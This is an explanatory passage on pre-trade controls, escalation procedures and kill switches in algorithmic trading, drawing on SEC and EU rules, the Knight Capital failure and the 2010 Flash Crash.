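Some of the ten trading firms in the FCA's 2025 review rechecked random samples of closed alerts about possible market abuse. The same method works for orders. If a reviewer wrongly closed 2% of alerts, a sample of 30 would have a 45% chance of including at least one of those mistakes, and a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance. Sampling is unlikely to catch a gross error, though. If there were one among 2,520 alerts, a sample of 150 would have only about a 6% chance of including it.

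The desk can fill that gap by planting errors. One planted order per reviewer each week would be one in 600 alerts, still too rare to change her habits much. The desk should tell her immediately whether she caught it. To keep her attentive as well, it might try a five-minute practice set each morning, but it should then count how many sound orders she stops, because such practice raised false alarms in the laboratory.

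### What the rules require

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, has applied since 2011 to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. A fund that trades through a broker is therefore subject to the broker's controls. In the European Union, the main regulation is Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, and the UK has its own version. The US and EU rules both require automatic controls before an order reaches the market.

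| Subject | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Price and size of an order | Reject orders outside appropriate price or size parameters, (c)(1)(ii) | Price collars and maximum order values and volumes, Article 15(1) |
| Repeated orders | Apply those parameters over a short period as well, and reject apparent duplicates, (c)(1)(ii) | Message limits, Article 15(1), and a cap on repeated executions of a strategy, Article 15(3) |
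| Total exposure | Reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the broker, (c)(1)(i) | Market and credit risk limits, Article 15(4) |
| Who controls the limits | The broker, directly and exclusively, with a narrow exception, (d) | The firm, with a special procedure for blocked orders, Article 15(6) |
| Yearly check | A review, and certification by the chief executive, (e) | Self-assessment and validation, Article 9 |

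RTS 6 is more specific about who must intervene. When a strategy reaches its cap on repeated executions, the system must disable it until a designated member of staff switches it back on. Article 15(6) allows a firm to override a block on an order only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, which would rule out a trader overriding a hard block alone.

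RTS 6 also regulates the handover from test to live trading. Under Article 5, a firm must show before deployment that an algorithm behaves as intended and keeps working in stressed markets. Article 7 requires a test environment separate from the live one. Article 8 requires limits on positions, on the number of instruments and trading venues, and on the price, value and number of orders. Article 10 requires an annual stress test at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

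Neither text sets the limits in dollars or euros. A firm could block baskets above $4 billion or above $400 billion, and either figure would be a pre-set threshold, but the firm has to justify the one it chooses.

US banks have separate guidance on the models themselves. Until 2026 this was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that people still cite widely. The Federal Reserve lists it as superseded by new guidance on 17 April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds the OCC's matching 2011 bulletin.

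The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of effective challenge, which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a fault in a model, enough independence to remain objective, and the standing in the organisation to have the fault corrected. The AXA Rosenberg employee who found the missing conversion had the expertise but not the standing. Many approval procedures check only that a second person signed, not whether that person meets these requirements.

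According to the guidance, validation generally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent need may start earlier if it takes more care, for example by limiting the model's use. Validators may also compare one model with another.

Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act on unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and doesn't cover hedge funds. It also excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules, so neither a plausibility test nor a conversion from decimals to percentages counts as a model. It recommends assessing how models interact, but a bank that validated each model separately could miss an error in the link between them.

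Generative AI and AI agents are also outside it. The OCC's November framework covers them for national banks but creates no new requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the framework's four illustrative risk tiers, with no scoring formula and no fixed controls for each. Steptoe concludes from the framework that naming a reviewer may achieve little unless that person has the information, authority and practical ability to step in. US regulators have already questioned banks about how they limit, monitor and approve what agents do, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

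### Controls without owners

The FCA's 2025 review found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms, and many of them blocked bad orders at an internal gateway. The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. Some firms had not clearly documented who owned them. Some compliance staff had a weak understanding of the controls, which limited their ability to challenge traders. Some lists of algorithms left out who had permission to run them.

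Some firms tested their algorithms by replaying recent market crises, adding new ones as they happened, while others tried few scenarios. Firms that bought algorithms from outside relied on the supplier's simulations, and some did not understand well how the supplier had developed the product. In market-abuse surveillance, a few staff sometimes had to handle a large number of alerts.

The FCA worked largely from the firms' own assessments and documents, followed by data requests and meetings. This approach can readily find a missing owner but is unlikely to find a limit that doesn't work. The findings also don't give the number of firms with each weakness. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom-of-information request, discloses that the regulator had required attestations from two firms. Attestations are formal assurances that a firm will make specified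 improvements.

EU supervisors reviewed pre-trade controls in 2024. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* describes the review as a follow-up to the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which Citigroup's basket order had set off. ESMA's resulting *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) gives guidance to firms and national supervisors. It explains that supervisors in different countries had diverged on pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing. Two firms with the same controls could therefore have received different verdicts, which makes good practice harder to identify from supervision alone.

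### Who sets the limits

If people manage controls this unevenly, a firm might prefer to automate the management as well. The best reason, given in Shen's editorial, is the number of controls. In its invented example, one algorithm has 280. Large firms run tens or hundreds of algorithms, and a hundred like this one would have 28,000 controls. Spending half an hour a year on each would take 14,000 hours, the work of about eight full-time employees, not counting time spent on changes. Trading systems change constantly and sometimes urgently, so Shen suggests that machine-learning software might partly replace the people who approve and validate the changes.

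The suggestion is sensible for much of this work, because people rarely do repetitive checks well. A program can confirm every night that all 28,000 controls are switched on and that they reject a bad test order. It would have found the limits in Webull's code that no option order ever reached, and it probably would have detected that Citigroup's London desk lacked a block.

Setting the limits requires human judgment. In the same editorial, Shen notes that the $128 million limit needs only a couple of lines of code, then asks who chose the figure, who approved it, where the firm recorded the reason, who can overwrite it, and how a legitimate larger order gets through. Software can store the answers, but somebody has to decide how much the firm is willing to lose, which depends more on its capital and clients than on past orders.

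A limit that resets itself can also be raised by the mistakes it should stop. Suppose a program sets the fund's limit at twice the largest order of the previous quarter. The largest genuine order was $20 million, so the limit is $40 million, and the $40 million order with the extra zero just passes. That order raises the next quarter's limit to $80 million. A mistaken order for $80 million would then raise it to $160 million, enough to admit the order for 4 million shares. A person who asked whether the $40 million order was intentional would have stopped the limit from rising.

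People are unreliable at this too, so a firm can divide the work between software and people according to how much harm a mistake would do. Software may tighten a limit by itself, because a limit that is too tight usually leads to a delayed order and a complaint. Only a named person outside the desk may loosen one, and every temporary change should expire automatically. With a 30-day expiry, the price control that Citigroup loosened for the pandemic would have returned to 5% in April 2020 unless someone had argued for keeping it at 15%.

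## Escalating a problem and stopping the system

Limits and reviewers will miss some errors, and once a faulty order is in the market, the loss depends on how soon somebody stops it. Knight's staff had to work out when to step in while the router kept trading. A firm can decide most of this in advance with an escalation procedure, under which staff pass a problem to someone with more authority or expertise within a set time.

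### Who hears about it, and what they may do alone

The procedure starts with a trigger, and some triggers can only be caused by a fault. If the child orders for the fund's 100,000-share purchase add up to 101,000 shares, the algorithm is broken, and software should stop it without human approval. A $200,000 loss could come from a fault or from an ordinary 5% fall in the share price, so the software should alert a person and start a clock. Losing the ability to monitor the system should also start the clock, as it did at Tyler Capital, which took 30 minutes to decide to stop.

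The alert should go to a named person on duty, because Knight's router emails went to a group of staff who generally didn't read them. The fund's procedure might look like this, though the times are illustrative.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | What they may do without asking | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | The trader in charge and the risk officer on duty, alerted together | 1 minute | Stop the algorithm and cancel its open orders | Software alerts the head of trading |
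| Second alert | The head of trading or a named deputy | 2 minutes | Stop every algorithm on the desk | Software stops the algorithm |
| After a stop | The head of trading and the risk officer | 15 minutes | Hedge or reduce positions, up to an agreed amount | The algorithm stays off, and the chief executive gets a call |
| Restart | The head of risk, after hearing from the trader and the technology staff | No limit | Restart at a small size | The algorithm stays off |

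The countdown should keep running after the trader opens the alert, until they choose to stop the system or let it continue. A decision to continue should expire after perhaps five minutes, so that a trader who is still investigating has to decide again.

Several people can stop the algorithm, but only one can restart it, because a needless stop costs the fund a few thousand dollars, while restarting a broken algorithm could cost far more. A trader who has just lost money may also be too eager to restart it and win the money back.

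RTS 6 requires an independent risk function alongside the trader, and this function must also be able to challenge the trader. The five-second deadline applies only to the alerts. The people who receive them must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must act as soon as possible after an alert, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. A firm could therefore meet the five-second deadline every time and still respond ten minutes late because nobody answered the phone.

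The same rules require that compliance staff can at all times reach someone who can use the kill switch, or use it themselves. Regulators and exchanges must always be able to reach the people doing the monitoring. The FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations* requires exchanges to monitor members' orders individually and in total, also with alerts within five seconds. The first call about a runaway algorithm may therefore come from outside the firm, and whoever answers it needs the authority to act.

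Staff can escalate a fault in a forecasting model through the same steps, but over days instead of minutes. For these faults, the procedure also needs to let staff bypass the model's owner. At AXA Rosenberg, the chairman who told staff to keep quiet about the error had written the original model.

### If nobody answers

Stopping is usually the right default because waiting costs more than a needless stop. Software should stop the algorithm on silence if

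q × m × t > (1 − q) × s

where q is the chance that the alert is real, m is the loss per minute if it is, t is the number of minutes before someone would otherwise answer, and s is the cost of stopping a sound system.

The fund's mistaken order for 4 million shares would cost about $1.6 million over three hours, or roughly $9,000 a minute. If the algorithm kept trading for twenty minutes while nobody responded to the alert, the fund would lose about $180,000. If the algorithm instead stopped halfway through a correct order for 100,000 shares, the fund would buy the other 50,000 a day late, which would cost about $2,000. Stopping is therefore the better default if more than about one alert in 90 flags a real error.

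A longer contact list makes an unanswered alert less likely, but by less than it seems. If each of three people answers within a minute 80% of the time, all three should miss fewer than 1% of alerts. That assumes their absences are unrelated, which isn't true on a public holiday. Citigroup's $444 billion basket of orders came on such a holiday, while the desk that normally monitored these orders was on leave.

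The calculation can also favor letting the system run. Suppose a trading firm has bought $50 million of shares and is about to sell futures against them to protect itself from a fall in the market. Stopping the system then leaves the whole $50 million exposed. If the firm estimates the cost of twenty minutes of that exposure in a turbulent market at $500,000, and a real fault would again cost $180,000, it should stop the system over an unanswered alert only if the alert is at least 74% likely to be real.

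For a strategy like this one, a better default is to block orders that add to the exposure and allow those that reduce it. This depends on the software's record of what the firm owns. If that record is wrong, an order that seems to reduce the exposure may increase it, so the system should block all orders when its record disagrees with the broker's. The firm should write down such exceptions for each strategy in advance, because a trader under pressure will find a reason not to stop.

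### Ten million dollars a minute

Suppose another firm's system develops the same fault as Knight's at 9:30, and the firm also loses about $10 million a minute. Its software raises an alert five seconds later. The trader opens the alert at 9:31, sees large positions that nobody ordered, and is ready to stop the router at 9:33. If the trader is allowed to stop it alone, the fault costs about $30 million.

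If only a manager can approve the stop, the trader calls the manager at 9:33. The manager doesn't answer, so the trader calls the deputy at 9:35. The deputy listens for four minutes, asks the technology staff whether there is a simpler explanation, and agrees to the stop at 9:42. Everyone has acted sensibly, but the nine-minute delay has cost $90 million.

| What stops the router | Time | Cost at $10 million a minute |
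|---|---|---|
| A block on positions that match no order, at $2 million | About 1 second | Under $200,000 |
| An automatic loss limit of $10 million | 1 minute | $10 million |
| A trader who may stop it alone | 3 minutes | $30 million |
| A trader who must first reach a manager | 12 minutes | $120 million |
| What happened at Knight | 45 minutes | More than $460 million |

The first row uses the $2 million limit that Knight had on its account for unmatched trades but did not enforce. The unwanted purchases and sales totaled about $6.65 billion, an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second.

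The costs are approximate because the loss can't have built up evenly. The SEC wrote that Knight "eventually" suffered it, which suggests that some of it arose after the orders had stopped, as the firm got rid of the shares. Loss limits in general can act late because a firm can hold billions of dollars of unwanted shares before their price has moved enough to show a loss. A limit on positions will usually act sooner. Both kinds of limit need up-to-date figures, and Knight's monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to calculate their outstanding exposure in real time.

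In its note *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale says that firms' controls need to include some that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. But an automatic stop only works on behaviour that somebody has defined in advance, so the trader still needs the authority to stop a system that merely looks wrong.

Calling the manager before stopping the system would be worthwhile if it prevented enough needless stops. If each needless stop cost $1 million in lost business, the manager would have to prevent 90 of them for each time the call delayed the response to a real fault. Few traders would stop their own algorithms needlessly that often. The trader can call the manager at 9:34, after turning off the router.

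### What each kind of stop leaves behind

"Stop" can mean several different things, and each leaves the firm with a different risk.

| Response | What it achieves | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the size of orders | Slows the loss | The fault keeps trading. At half size, Knight would still have lost $5 million a minute |
| Stop new orders | Ends the flow from the faulty program | Orders already at the exchange can still trade |
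| Cancel open orders | Removes those orders | The firm keeps what it has already bought or sold, perhaps without the matching hedge |
| Close positions | Ends the exposure | The loss becomes final, the trades move the price, and a wrong record leads to wrong trades |
| Return to the previous software version | May remove the fault | Orders and positions stay as they were, and the old version may be faulty too |

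For a suspected gross error, the firm should normally use the kill switch to stop new orders and cancel open ones at the same time. If the doubt is about a forecast, reducing size is a better response, because the system is working as designed and may only be wrong about the market. The European Commission's rules require a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the exchanges it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, staff could not stop part of the system without shutting all of it down, and they would hesitate much longer before doing so.

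A kill switch can leave the fund exposed, just as a limit that blocks half of a pair of trades can. Suppose someone hits it when the fund has bought $4 million of one bank's shares but sold only $2 million of the $4 million it meant to sell of another's. If all bank shares then fall 5%, the fund loses $200,000 on the first bank and gains $100,000 on the second. Somebody on duty could prevent most of the $100,000 net loss by selling $2 million of bank index futures by hand, if they have permission and know how. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading, and to have arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions afterwards.

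Closing positions in a hurry can also make things worse. Knight's $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales partly offset each other, so a 1% rise or fall in the whole market would have changed their combined value by only about $3.5 million. If Knight had sold everything it had bought before buying back anything it had sold, a 1% rise would have cost it $31.5 million. Staff need to stop the faulty program and then work out the whole position before they trade out of any part of it.

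Restoring the previous version of the software is a repair, so it should come after the system is stopped. Knight tried it while the router was still trading and spread the fault from one server to eight. If the router had been stopped first, the same mistake would only have delayed the repair.

### The Flash Crash

Stops that protect individual firms can together hurt the market, as they did in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. US share indices, already down more than 4% from the previous day, fell another 5–6% in minutes, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) has an edited summary of the report's account.

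At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. Its algorithm sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Under that rule, the algorithm's own selling can lead it to sell faster. If 100,000 contracts trade in one minute, the algorithm sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth and double the volume, it sells 18,000, even though no new buyer has arrived. On the day, high-frequency traders did something similar, trading more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds and ending up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The group finished its sale in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same quantity, made partly by hand, had taken it more than five hours.

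By 2:45, the value of unfilled buy orders for E-Minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion that morning to about $58 million. Duffy (2010) testified to the US Senate on behalf of the Chicago exchange that the price fell 12.75 index points in about half a second, on sales of just 1,100 contracts. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

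CME Group, which owns the exchange, pointed out that the share market had no such pause and kept falling steeply after the futures had stopped. This comparison is somewhat better evidence that the pause helped than the recovery alone. But it comes from the company that designed the pause, and most shares also recovered by about 3 p.m.

The second half of the crash took place in individual shares, and the damage there was caused by trading firms' own stops. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had systems that paused automatically after a sharp price move, to give staff time to assess the market. The staff had good reasons to be careful, because the prices might have been bad data and some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Some firms came back with worse prices or smaller offers, and a significant number left the market. Others switched to manual trading but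 could cover only some of their stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

Sell orders still kept arriving, including many stop-loss orders from small investors, which tell a broker to sell once the price falls to a set level. Some could be filled only at stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers post far from the market when they don't want to trade. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices, some at a penny or less.

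Firms that each pause trading as a precaution can together cause a crash. Suppose twenty firms are each ready to buy 5,000 shares near the current price, and sellers arrive with 40,000. If one firm pauses, the other nineteen can still buy 95,000, and the price hardly moves. If seventeen pause, the remaining three buy 15,000, and the other 25,000 sell to bidders at far lower prices. If all twenty have set their systems to pause after a 5% fall, they all stop buying as soon as the price falls that far.

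In *From latent risk to market collapse*, Haynes (2026) explains flash crashes with the Swiss Cheese Model from aviation safety, in which an accident happens when the holes in several layers of defence line up. The layers include circuit breakers, algorithmic controls and human intervention. The model is useful, but it could mislead anyone who assumes the holes line up by chance, because in the example a single price fall opens all of them.

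No firm can fix this by itself, because a firm that keeps buying in a crash takes all of the risk while most of the benefit goes to the sellers. Min and Borch therefore conclude that firms' precautions must be combined with market-wide measures. Unlike a firm's pause, an exchange's pause holds back sellers as well as buyers and gives buyers time to return. After the crash, US regulators introduced a rule that paused trading in a covered security on all exchanges for five minutes if its price had moved 10% within five minutes. The market-wide kill switches for AI that Breeden has raised as a possibility would extend the same idea.

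Firms can still write better stopping rules. The mutual fund group's algorithm was pushing the price down, so a rule that paused it after a 2% fall would have protected the group and eased the pressure on the market. A firm that supplies offers to buy could instead withdraw in steps, first halving the size of its offers, then lowering their price, and leaving only if the fall continues, though this exposes it to the market for longer. It should withdraw gradually only while it is confident that its own systems are working properly. If it suspects a fault in them, it should stop trading completely.

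Not everyone accepts the regulators' account of the cause. Borch (2016), in *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash*, notes that a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating markets by spoofing, and that people still dispute whether his trading could have caused the crash. Borch also argues that the crash's real economic effects were rather limited and much less grave than those of the 1987 crash. Neither point conflicts with what firms told the regulators about pausing, but we can't tell from one afternoon how often such pauses do more harm than good.

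### Starting again

The firms that paused trading in 2010 had to decide during the crash whether to resume. They reported asking whether the prices were real, how the moves had affected their positions and profits, and whether their systems could handle the volume. They also worried that exchanges might cancel some trades and leave them with only one side of a deal. All four concerns would suit any restart checklist.

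That evening, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, FINRA, agreed to cancel trades at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 level. Suppose a firm bought 1,000 shares of a $40 stock at $14 and sold them at $20, for an apparent profit of $6,000. The exchange cancels the purchase, which was 65% below the 2:40 price, but lets the sale stand because it was only 50% below. The firm now owes 1,000 shares that cost $40 each and that it sold for $20, so it loses $20,000.

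Before restarting after a fault of its own, a firm needs to compare its positions with its brokers' records, find the cause, and run the orders that set off the fault through the repaired program in a test environment. RTS 6 requires a designated person to review every material change to a live trading system beforehand, in proportion to the size of the change. It also requires a record of what each change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. The rules make no exception for hurried repairs during an incident, when mistakes are most likely.

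The first live orders should be small. At 1% of normal size, a fault as bad as Knight's would lose about $100,000 a minute, which gives people time to notice. The orders should also cover every part of the system. If Knight had sent ten trial orders of the relevant type to its eight servers at random, there would have been a 26% chance that none reached the server with the old code. Knight would have needed 23 orders to bring that chance below 5%. Sending one order to each of the eight servers would have guaranteed that the server with the old code received one.

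### Drills and reviews

RTS 6 requires firms to test their shutdown and continuity arrangements every year, and to train staff in them. The scenarios must cover the loss of staff, systems, suppliers and data. Firms must also periodically test their contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in time. The annual stress test must cover the kill switch and the monitoring as well as the algorithms. This is sensible because a runaway algorithm produces so many messages that it could slow both.

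One drill a year gives staff little practice. If twelve people take turns on duty and the firm drills whoever is there, each practises about once every twelve years. With monthly drills, each would practise about once a year. Some drills should come without warning, on a holiday or while the usual head of trading is away.

The most useful result of a drill is the time from the alert to the last cancelled order. Staff who know the procedure may still need four minutes to find the right screen, which would cost $40 million at Knight's rate of loss. The firm should also test the real kill switch, for instance on a few tiny orders priced too far from the market to trade, because an untested switch may miss an exchange that the firm joined last year.

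After a real incident, the review should establish when the first sign appeared, who could have stopped the system then, and why they didn't. It should then look for the same weakness in other systems, which Knight did not do after its accident in 2011. RTS 6 helps with the first task because it requires firms' surveillance systems to be able to replay past orders and trades in detail.

The firm should also review needless stops, but more gently. If a trader who stopped a sound algorithm has to spend an afternoon explaining the lost profit, the next trader will wait for more evidence before stopping one. The firm can ask what made the system look broken and adjust the alert. It should also tell the trader plainly that stopping was the right decision given what the screen showed.
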